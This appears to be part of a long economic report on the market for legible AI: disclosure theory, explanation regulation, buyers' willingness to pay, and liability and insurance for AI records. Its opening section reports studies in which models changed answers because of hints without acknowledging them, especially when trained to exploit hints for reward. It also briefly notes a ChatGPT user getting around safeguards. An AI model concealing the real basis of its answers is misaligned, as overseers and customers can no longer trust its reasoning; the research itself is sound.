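The lemons argument matters for AI only if some systems appear legible but are not. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving models a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

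Young ran a similar test on 12 newer open-weight models, with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a Stanford professor and 35.5% of those that told the model it had given the same answer before. Neither a model's size nor the length of its reasoning reliably predicted how often it acknowledged hints.

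These rates also depend heavily on the judging method. Young's main figures come from a single AI judge. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges, put the overall rate at 82.6%. It raised the rate for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%, moving the model from seventh place to first, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either rate.

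Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so the low rates may overstate the problem. But if specialists can't agree on whether a given chain of thought is faithful, a bank's purchasing department is unlikely to be able to judge this when choosing between models.

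Customers often see only the final answer, which discloses less than the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. So a model that is fairly legible to someone who reads its reasoning can still mislead customers who see only its answers.

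### Explanations chosen to suit the seller

The explanation tools that lenders attach to opaque models give the seller even more choice over what to disclose. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant but would have approved the loan if the applicant had either earned €10,000 more or lived in a different district. Both explanations are true, but the bank will prefer to give the first because the second might lead to a discrimination claim.

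*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this problem has no technical solution. A complex model usually allows many explanations of a single decision, and the provider can choose among them without anyone noticing. Outsiders with limited access can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision, and those with enough access to check further would learn more by testing the decisions directly.

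Bordt and colleagues limit this argument to cases where the two sides want different things. An engineer debugging a model wants the most useful explanation, and so does a company developing a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. Explanation tools can therefore help developers but be nearly useless to a rejected applicant.

### Why competition might force disclosure

An opposing theory, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed in 1981, predicts that sellers will reveal their quality even when no rule requires it. Suppose five suppliers have models whose legibility is worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to buyers, and each can prove its model's legibility for free.

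1. If nobody discloses, buyers pay the average, 60. The suppliers at 80 and 100 can do better by proving their scores.
2. Buyers now know that the silent suppliers average 40, so the supplier at 60 discloses too.
3. The last two average 30, so the supplier at 40 discloses.
4. Only the supplier at 20 is left, and its silence gives it away.

Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if suppliers know their quality and can prove it cheaply, and buyers assume that any supplier who discloses nothing has the worst quality.

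Each of these assumptions is less likely to hold for AI. A developer may not know how faithful its model's reasoning is, and as Young's two methods show, it has no agreed way to prove faithfulness. Proof may also be expensive, especially if the developer has to reveal reasoning that rivals could copy. If disclosure costs 25 in the example, the suppliers at 80 and 100 still disclose, but the supplier at 60 would keep 35 by disclosing and 40 by staying silent with the bottom two.

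Buyers also can't tell whether a supplier that stays silent has a bad model or a high cost of disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that when these costs vary unpredictably, full unravelling, in which every supplier discloses, is not a robust outcome if an equilibrium with partial disclosure also exists. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning from customers, who might reasonably attribute this to trade secrets and think no worse of the models.

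The record in other industries is mixed. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that makers of good food products tend to disclose nutrition information voluntarily while makers of bad ones often don't, and that buyers changed what they bought once labels became compulsory. AI developers do sometimes volunteer bad news, as OpenAI did when it reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, but buyers could not use that report to compare Astra with a rival's model.

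### Why firms might stop short of full explanation

Competition may fall short even if buyers can see exactly how much each firm explains and explaining is free. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two firms in this position, such as lenders that assess applicants with AI. Apart from a fixed amount that is the same for both firms, a customer's benefit from buying is

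θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

The first two terms are the product's quality q, weighted by how much the customer cares about quality (θ), minus the price p. The last term is the loss from a poor explanation. The explanation level ξ runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The customer's case needs an explanation of type x, the firm's method supplies type e, and the misfit cost t is how much the customer loses per unit of distance between the two. A firm pays βq² to supply quality q, so a higher β makes quality more expensive.

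Two firms with different explanation methods sit at opposite ends of the line. Each suits the customers nearest to it, and can charge them more because the other firm's explanations would fit them badly. Fuller explanations shrink this advantage. At ξ = 1, either firm's explanation suits everyone equally well, and the firms have to compete harder on price. Without regulation, both therefore choose

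ξ = 1 − 1/(36βt)

The level of explanation is 1 − 1/3.6, or about 0.72, when βt = 0.1, and 1 − 1/36, or about 0.97, when βt = 1. For a lender whose model used eight facts about each applicant, the first level would mean explaining roughly six of them and the second nearly all eight. So firms explain more when customers care more about explanations or when quality is expensive.

The exact formula is fragile because the preprint's expressions for quality become zero divided by zero at this level. The result also applies only where customers choose between the firms mainly on explanations. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, the version later published in *Marketing Science*, concludes more cautiously that partial explanations can be an equilibrium.

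Mohammadi and colleagues think a full-transparency rule can harm consumers because it removes the difference that lets both firms make money. If both must explain at level ξ in such a market, each earns

t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β)

At ξ = 1 the first term disappears and each firm makes a loss, so both leave the market and customers get no product. In *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, Davis reports a milder version of the argument, in which partial explanations encourage firms to offer better products.

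The preprint's case against mandates is narrower than its title suggests. When firms use different explanation methods, requiring full explanation maximises total welfare (profits plus consumers' benefit) whenever βt is below 4/9, which includes the 0.1 example. At βt = 1, the best compulsory level is 1 − 1/72, or about 0.99, slightly more than the firms would choose. The published version finds that flexible rules beat both full transparency and no regulation. The model assumes that every explanation is true, so the shortfall in explanation it predicts would add to the lemons problem.

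### What an overseer gives up by insisting on simplicity

Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explanations do not reduce accuracy, and cite Rudin in support. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, assume that they do, but still oppose a general rule of full transparency. In their model, a regulator oversees a lender that may want to distort its predictions, for example by understating the risk of loans it would like to make. The regulator can either require a model simple enough to read in full, or allow a complex model and audit a simplified description of it. The simple model prevents the distortion but adapts badly to new conditions.

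Whether the regulator should allow a complex model or require a simple one depends on which error is larger. Suppose the lender's distortion would shift predicted default rates by 2 percentage points, while a simple model would typically miss by 3 because conditions had changed. If harm grows with the square of the error, the distortion causes 4 units of harm and the simple model causes 9, so the regulator should allow complexity. If the simple model would miss by only 1 point, the regulator should require it. Rudin's results on tabular data suggest that lending may often be closer to the second case.

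Blattner and colleagues also find that audits work best when they target a specific kind of cheating. Most explanation tools describe a model's average behaviour, which can look fine while the model understates risk for one group of borrowers. An auditor who knows what the lender stands to gain can examine the predictions for that group directly. In the simplest cases, the result is as good as if the lender had no wish to cheat. A bank buying a model could use the same method without a regulator if its supplier allowed the audit and the bank knew what to look for.

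### Who pays the auditor

A reliable certificate would solve the lemons problem in the hospital example. A certified legible model would sell for $120, so its supplier could pay up to $15 for the certificate and still break even. But a false certificate would earn a supplier of imitations an extra $40 per sale by raising its price from $80 to $120. If suppliers choose and pay their own auditors, a careless auditor's most profitable customers are the firms that should fail. The auditor's reputation limits this only if somebody eventually discovers the false certificates, which may take years because legibility is a credence quality, one that buyers can't easily judge even after purchase.

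Buyers have better incentives but face a free-rider problem. If an audit costs $50,000 and is worth $5,000 to each hospital, no hospital will commission it alone, though eleven could split the cost and each pay less than the audit is worth to them. Large banks might pay for their own. Evidence from simpler products is encouraging. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which restaurant hygiene grades improved practices and buyers paid more for verified quality. But they also cite hospital report cards that led providers to select their patients, so even an accurate score can distort what it measures.

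Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that private regulators compete for business under government licences. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a low rate of accidents or no unjustified discrimination in hiring, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The companies would still pay their regulators, but a regulator that let them miss those outcomes could lose its licence. Clark works at Anthropic, which would presumably be among the companies paying.

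This scheme is only partly a market remedy, because the law creates the demand. It would mandate legible design only if the government made legibility one of the outcomes, and it would then need a measure that regulators couldn't choose for themselves. A regulator free to choose between Young's two methods could change Qwen3.5-27B's score by 30 points.

Standard disclosures would make suppliers easier to compare. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) want AI companies to report serious incidents and important changes to safety guardrails in the same filings that listed companies make to American investors. They complain that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private at the time, could raise vast sums without such filings. Buyers can also learn more from omissions when the form is standard, because they can see which box a supplier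 left blank. But these filings cover what matters to investors, so a switch to latent reasoning that raised profits might appear there only as a favorable change.

Buyers need an auditor less when anyone can run the test. Young could examine 12 open-weight models because their reasoning was readable, and running the main AI judge over all 10,276 cases cost $48.99, which a trade association or a newspaper could afford. Outsiders can put the same questions to a closed model with hidden reasoning, but they will see only its answers. Young found that most of the acknowledgements were missing from the answers.

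## What customers will pay for explanations

People generally like explanations, and some will pay for them, perhaps even when they can't check them. Whatever they pay adds to b, the firm's own benefit from legibility. But customers usually care more about accuracy, and the explanations they buy seldom require a legible design.

### How researchers put a price on a feature

The simplest way to find out what customers will pay is to ask them. In Usercentrics' *Over half of consumers will pay more for brands that are transparent* (2026), 52% of consumers worldwide and 73% of those in Germany said they would pay more for brands that are open about how they use AI with customers' data. The average premium was 7% worldwide and 9% in Germany. But respondents didn't have to pay the premium they named, and Usercentrics sells privacy software, so it benefits from the result. The question was also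 limited to data use, which has little to do with how an AI reaches its results.

In a choice experiment, participants repeatedly choose between products with different features and prices, so they must give up some things to get others. According to *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), the method assumes that people choose whatever gives them the most value overall, so their choices reveal how much each feature matters to them. *What is in a Price?* (2025) describes how researchers use these choices to score each feature and convert the scores into money.

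Suppose explanations add 0.4 points to the score of an AI assistant, and each extra euro a month takes away 0.1. Explanations are then worth 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = €4 a month. If two assistants differ only in explanations and price, and the one with explanations leads by d points, the standard model predicts that a share 1/(1 + e^−d) of choices will go to it:

| Extra monthly price for explanations | d | Share choosing explanations |
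|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| €4 | 0 | 50% |
| €10 | −0.6 | 35% |

So even if explanations are worth only €4 to the average customer, a supplier might do well by charging €10 to fewer people.

Participants in most choice experiments spend imaginary money. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, used real money. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants, and the researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing it got access and paid that cost rather than their bid. Participants who bid too low risked missing a subscription they wanted, and those who bid too high risked paying more than it was worth to them, so their best strategy was to state their true maximum.

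### What consumers and job applicants want

An early choice experiment found little willingness to pay. König, Wurster and Siewert (2022), in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, offered personal AI assistants to more than 1,000 people in Germany. Participants hardly cared about energy efficiency. They valued explanations, but a small extra cost cancelled the benefit. In a 2021 draft, König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand would hardly bring about explainable AI and that regulation was needed to do so.

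Explanations did better in a game described in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), where participants received free financial advice and later had to pay for it. On average, they offered 1.005 game coins for AI advice without an explanation and 1.774 with one, or 76.5% more. Bids in game coins are a poor guide to what households would pay in real money. The explanations that raised bids most were short and simple, so a supplier could probably provide them without changing its model.

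*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that people disliked counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision, unless the decision had gone against them.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between AI hiring systems. The researchers varied each system's features independently and measured how much each change raised the chance that people would choose it:

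| Change to the hiring system | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| The system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

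Explanations mattered to applicants a little under half as much as the large cut in errors, and applicants valued explanations about the same at every error rate. Audits scored low, which suggests that certificates may do little to sell legible systems, although these audits covered only bias. A bigger problem for the market is that employers, not job applicants, buy hiring systems, and employers pay for explanations only if they expect to gain from them.

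### What business buyers want

Berger and von Garrel's *How to design a value-based Chatbot for the manufacturing industry* (2023) reports the most encouraging result from business buyers. In the study, 162 decision-makers at German manufacturers saw ten sets of three offers for an internal chatbot. The most attractive combination of features cost €450 per 1,000 requests and included a model that explains its own conclusions. The same chatbot without explanations would have cost €375, so these buyers accepted a 20% premium.

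If buyers paid that much for a legible design, the premium would cover a tenfold increase in computing costs as long as those costs originally made up no more than about 2% of the price. That would be enough for the hospital scan in the earlier example, but not for a general chatbot. But Berger and von Garrel set the price of each feature in advance, so their experiment can't show how much more buyers would have paid. Nobody spent real money, and almost half the participants accepted an offer in all ten rounds, which may mean the offers were too cheap.

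Buyers also seem to want reasons for particular results more than they want to understand the whole model. Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues (2025), in *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems*, asked 120 people with experience in industrial maintenance or engineering to weigh the qualities of AI systems that predict machine failures. Performance received 61% of the total weight, effort 21% and transparency 18%. The researchers divided transparency between visual explanations of single predictions and explanations of the model's structure.

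Multiplying the weights through gives predictive accuracy about 55% of the total, reasons for single predictions 14%, and the model's structure only 4%. Legible design is closest to structure, which the most experienced participants weighted even less than the others did. But the data are from April 2020, and people who have since worked with more capable AI may have different priorities.

*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) found more support for legibility. Its 468 participants imagined choosing a system for an organisation, with either full transparency and 75% accuracy, partial transparency and 85%, or no transparency and 95%. The mean and spread of the answers imply that about a third chose each option. That third who chose full transparency would accept five times as many errors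 as the most accurate system makes in order to understand the system they used.

These participants had no money or customers to lose, so real buyers would probably be less willing to accept worse performance in exchange for transparency. But the performance gap in the study was also unusually large. Many more buyers might choose the transparent system if it were only a point or two behind, as it often would be on tables of data.

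Some business users have reasons to avoid explanations. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers for a real $10,000 loan and let them choose whether to see an AI's predictions of default and the explanations for them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% chose to see the predictions but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were especially keen to see predictions and avoid explanations. This difference faded when the experiment hid the borrowers' demographics, which suggests that these participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination that might have obliged them to give up a profitable choice.

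Chan also found that people undervalue explanations that would help them. In a second experiment, an AI labelled a loan high-risk, and participants could pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap was the reason, they could discount the warning. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenters walked them through this reasoning.

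Suppliers could correct this mistake by teaching customers how to use explanations. But the study's registration, Chan's *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), lists curiosity and a sense of control as other reasons to pay, and an inaccurate explanation can satisfy both. Explanations can also lead to worse decisions than AI recommendations alone, according to a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals described in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026).

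### What companies say they look for

Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, reports on a survey of 600 chief information officers. In it, 92% said they had been asked at least once to defend an AI result they couldn't fully explain, and 85% said gaps in explainability had delayed or blocked the use of a system. If so, explanations can determine whether a company uses an AI system. But Dataiku has an interest in this finding, and the figures don't show whether these companies would accept less accuracy or a higher price in return for explanations.

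Explainability is less prominent in surveys about buying. *Global Corporate Survey 2026*, by the analyst firm Verdantix, found that buyers' main priorities were security credentials and how well AI agents connect to other systems, though they also wanted predictable costs. In Futurum's *GenAI, Features, Are the Top Criteria for Future Enterprise Software Purchases* (2025), the leading criteria were generative AI, named by 40.6% of buyers, and the range of features, named by 39.6%. The software marketplace G2 found that efficiency was the main reason to pay more for AI, at 84%. All three firms do business with software suppliers, but they have no obvious reason to play down explainability.

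Rankings like these don't show whether explainability ever determines which vendor wins a contract. It could matter a great deal to a bank choosing between two equally secure products and still rank low across all buyers.

### Demand that comes from the law

Some customers want explanations because a law requires them. American lenders, for example, must give applicants their reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B governs how lenders communicate these refusals, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed the regulation effective 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) leave the duty to give reasons in place.

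Lenders can't pass this duty to a supplier. Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* summarises an earlier CFPB circular that held lenders responsible for adverse-action notices even when another company provided the model. This gives lenders a reason to demand explanations from suppliers, but not necessarily legible designs. The public will learn less about why lenders refuse small-business loans, because a 2026 rule drops the reasons for denial from the data lenders must report on them, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

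In April 2026, regulators loosened their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. The new version isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It mentions interpretability measures and comparison with other models as ways to assess a model, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

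The Federal Reserve still advises banks to understand the models they buy, but it acknowledges that suppliers may withhold the code, data or method as proprietary. Even a large bank with a regulator's backing may therefore buy a model without being able to see how it works.

Hiring is a useful comparison because American employers have no similar general duty to explain rejections to applicants. New York City requires bias audits of certain hiring tools and notice to candidates. Wang and colleagues cite surveys in which about two-thirds of Americans would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet the share of organisations using AI for human resources rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

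In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, people choosing a hiring system favoured transparency about as much as people choosing a lending system. Both groups favoured it more than people choosing a medical system did. If real buyers have similar preferences, the law explains better than customer demand why refused borrowers get reasons and rejected job applicants often don't.

### What customers have bought so far

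Actual purchases show little sign that customers will pay more for legibility. *Zahlungsbereitschaft für KI hat sich erhöht* (2026), a survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom, found that 13% of AI users in Germany pay for it, up from 8% a year earlier. Those who pay spend an average of €20 a month, mainly for access to more capable models.

Many large companies have also bought opaque models. eWEEK's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that a survey of 100 of the world's largest companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found the market consolidating around a few dominant suppliers. The firm reports that 46% of OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.2 or its Pro version in their operations. Of all respondents, 54% said that reasoning models had sped up their adoption of AI, citing reasons that included greater trust through accuracy and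 explainability. But OpenAI's customers see at most a summary of the reasoning, which may have been enough for some of these companies.

No legible language model of similar ability was on sale, so these figures don't show customers choosing opaque models over legible ones. Courts had a choice between more comparable options, COMPAS and the free three-rule list, and they kept using COMPAS. So far there is little evidence that any supplier earns more because its language model is legible by design.

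The explanations customers get are usually lists of reasons for one decision, links to the documents behind an answer, or logs of what an agent did. A supplier can provide all three with an opaque model. In G2's research, "visibility" meant a dashboard of the customer's own usage, and buyers were content to let the supplier manage the underlying AI.

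## How liability and insurance reward or punish keeping a readable record

Few customers pay extra for legibility, but a firm may still gain from it when its system causes harm. Suppose an AI device injures a patient. With a readable record of what the device did, the manufacturer may be able to prove that the company took care, or that a supplier's component was at fault. Engineers who read the record in time might have prevented the injury. But the patient's lawyers can demand the same record, and they may find that the engineers knew about the fault and did nothing.

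### When a record costs more than it saves

In an invented example, a medical AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. A readable record costs $20,000 a year and lets engineers catch half the faults, which cuts the chance to 1%.

The amount the firm expects to pay victims depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, it pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, but the victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Under negligence, the victim has to prove that the firm was careless. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they invested, so the victims of a company with $2 million can collect at most $2 million.

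The last percentage in each sum below is the victim's chance of proving the case.

| Situation | Expected payout with a record | Expected payout without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 1% × $10m × 90% = $90,000 | 2% × $10m × 30% = $60,000 |
| Strict liability, firm has only $2m | 1% × $2m × 90% = $18,000 | 2% × $2m × 30% = $12,000 |
| Negligence, firm acts on the record | 1% × $10m × 10% = $10,000 | 2% × $10m × 20% = $40,000 |
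| Negligence, firm ignores the record | 2% × $10m × 95% = $190,000 | 2% × $10m × 20% = $40,000 |

Under strict liability, keeping the record prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year but raises the firm's expected payouts by $30,000, because it halves the harm while tripling the chance that victims can prove their case. A record lowers payouts only if it reduces harm by a larger factor than it raises the chance of proof. If victims could always prove their case, the firm would save the full $100,000 by keeping the record. Limited liability shrinks both the added payouts and the potential savings, so a small company has less reason to either keep a record or avoid one.

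Under a negligence rule, the firm gains from keeping a readable record only if it acts on what it reads. After paying for the record, a firm that acts on it is $10,000 better off than one with no record, while a firm that ignores it is $170,000 worse off. So a firm should keep the record only if it is more than 94% sure that its staff will respond. It is hard to be that sure when a company's models write more text than anyone can read, and a firm with doubts may prefer to have no record. The calculation changes if courts treat the failure to keep a record as careless in itself.

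Being candid about such records is also risky, because anyone suing over the Hugging Face break-in could quote OpenAI's own estimate that its current monitors would have raised an alert in time.

### A model of firms that hide from auditors

Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, analyse a similar choice, but with a regulator that audits and fines firms instead of victims who sue. The firm chooses how explainable to make its algorithm (x) and how likely the algorithm is to comply with the rules (p), so as to minimise

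C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p)mη(x)F

C is the cost of moving explainability away from the level the technology would otherwise have, and Ψ is the cost of compliance. The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct (1 − p), the frequency of audits (m), the chance that an audit detects the misconduct (η) and the fine (F). Explainability makes compliance cheaper because the firm can find its own faults, but it may also help the auditor find them.

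If explainability doesn't help the auditor, audits always lead the firm to invest in it. If it helps the auditor a lot, the firm may do the opposite and make its algorithm harder to read on purpose. In a worked case where misconduct does 1 unit of harm and the fine is 4, the firm invests only if

b ≤ η₀³

Here η₀ is the share of misconduct that audits catch at the original level of explainability, and b is how much that share would rise with full explainability. If audits already catch half of misconduct, the firm invests in explainability as long as full explainability would add no more than 12.5 percentage points. If they catch only a fifth, that limit falls to less than one point. Doubling the fine doubles the limit. Weak audits with small fines are therefore the most likely to encourage opacity. Lambin and Raizonville conclude that in such cases it may be better to have no audits, or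 to set a minimum standard of explainability.

Forcing firms to reveal how explainable their algorithms are can also backfire, because a regulator may focus its audits on the explainable ones, where they are more likely to succeed. All of this assumes the regulator has to prove misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville remark, without modelling it, that requiring firms to prove their innocence would greatly strengthen the incentive to be explainable.

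### Court fights over AI logs

Courts have already made AI companies hand over large numbers of records. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence that it reproduces their articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve all its output logs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025). OpenAI offered only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), but on 5 January 2026 a judge upheld orders to produce a sample of 20 million anonymised logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business.

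The law firm Anderson Kill points out that the order left out temporary and deleted chats, so a company that keeps less may have less to hand over. But deleting records is also risky. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what their lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers allege that the company deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

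In the same litigation, however, the judge refused to make The New York Times produce records from its own internal AI tool. K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026) explains that the judge found the records irrelevant and the request disproportionate. There were tens of thousands of entries to review, so a record's volume can sometimes protect it from disclosure.

Failing to keep a record can also cause legal trouble. In May 2026 a federal court ordered the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group suing Shell, to produce the prompts its expert had used to analyse documents with AI. The group replied that the prompts do not exist, and the court put the order on hold while it considers the objection, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane warns that opponents can use missing prompts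 to accuse a party of destroying evidence.

The lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, may do OpenAI more damage. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) lists victims, their families and the provincial government among those suing. On 3 December a federal judge in California refused to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court will unseal them on 8 December with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* says the magazine Mother Jones had already reported that ChatGPT told the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

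These disputes concern prompts and answers, but courts would presumably apply the same test of relevance to a model's chain of thought. The chain of thought could be worse for the developer if the model had written that a request looked dangerous and then answered it anyway.

Reading the records can also lead to lawsuits. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by ChatGPT users who allege that outside companies review conversations without their consent.

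### How European law makes opacity less rewarding

A revised product liability law will soon change this calculation in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability for defective products, counts software as a product, and applies to anything that reaches the market after 8 December 2026. A case would run roughly as follows:

1. The victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible.
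2. The court orders the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets, and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable way.
3. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the defendant does disclose it, but the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it.
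5. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's preamble, as published by the Council of the European Union, adds that people harmed by an AI system don't have to explain its particular characteristics or how these make the case harder to prove. The defendant may also have to compile the evidence it has into new documents.

If these rules raise the victim's chance of winning without a record from 30% to 80%, the firm's expected payout without a record in the earlier example rises from $60,000 to $160,000. Its expected payout with a record stays at $90,000, so keeping one now saves $70,000 and costs $20,000. The company with only $2 million would save $14,000, so it would still not keep one.

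The law therefore still lets a firm build a system that nobody can follow, but makes the firm more likely to pay damages when nobody can explain an accident. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a firm whose model uses latent reasoning would have less to disclose. The presumption for complex cases narrows that loophole.

Developers also gain less from choosing not to look for defects. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. That state is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the firm itself knew. If a published interpretability method could have revealed the fault, a developer that never tried it might still be liable.

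Records also matter when a manufacturer that has compensated a victim tries to recover the money from the supplier of a faulty component, although a small software supplier can have its customer waive the right to recover by contract. A device maker that rents a language model with hidden reasoning can log only the prompts and answers, so it has a reason to negotiate for access to the reasoning too. That access would let at least one customer, as well as the developer, read the model's reasoning.

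The directive supports keeping evidence in general more than it supports legible design. A defendant could try to rebut a presumption with test results and ordinary logs from an opaque model. The victim must also show that a defect is likely, which may be impossible if the harm looks like bad luck.

Many AI decisions are also outside its scope. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data not used professionally, but not a refused loan or a lost job. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that lost money isn't covered either, and that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer.

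National governments have to write the directive into their own law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found that Austria's parliament had no government bill to consider five days before the deadline.

Separate European rules on AI liability are further away. The European Commission proposed them in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new rules, while the centre-right thinks existing law is enough. In the United States, senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

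### What insurers reward

An insurer that pays a firm's damages takes over much of the firm's incentive to avoid them. If it charges every firm the same premium, the firm loses its financial reason to keep a record. A discount for record-keeping would restore that reason, but the insurer will offer one only if the law makes firms with records less expensive to insure. In the example, under ordinary strict liability, an insurer expects to pay $90,000 for a firm with a record and $60,000 for a firm without one, so it would rather insure the firm without a record. Under the European presumptions, it could take up to $70,000 off the premium of a firm that kept a record.

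Some insurers exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that remove generative AI from general liability cover. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns insurance brokers that Germany's new product liability law may leave gaps in their business customers' existing policies. A wealthy firm without cover keeps its full incentive to prevent harm because it must pay any damages itself, but the victims of a small firm may get nothing if it can't pay.

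Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched one with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla assesses a model's performance before offering cover, and the policy pays out if performance later falls too far. This rewards testing, which a firm can do even on an opaque model. There is little public evidence that any insurer charges less for better logs or for a model whose internals people can read.

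*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes using interpretability as evidence for private audits, certificates and insurance. Developers would build models from separable parts and keep permanent logs that link each decision to the parts that produced it. Certifiers would alter those parts to check that they still behaved the same way after each update. Insurers would examine how robust the safety-critical parts were and look for known patterns of deception.

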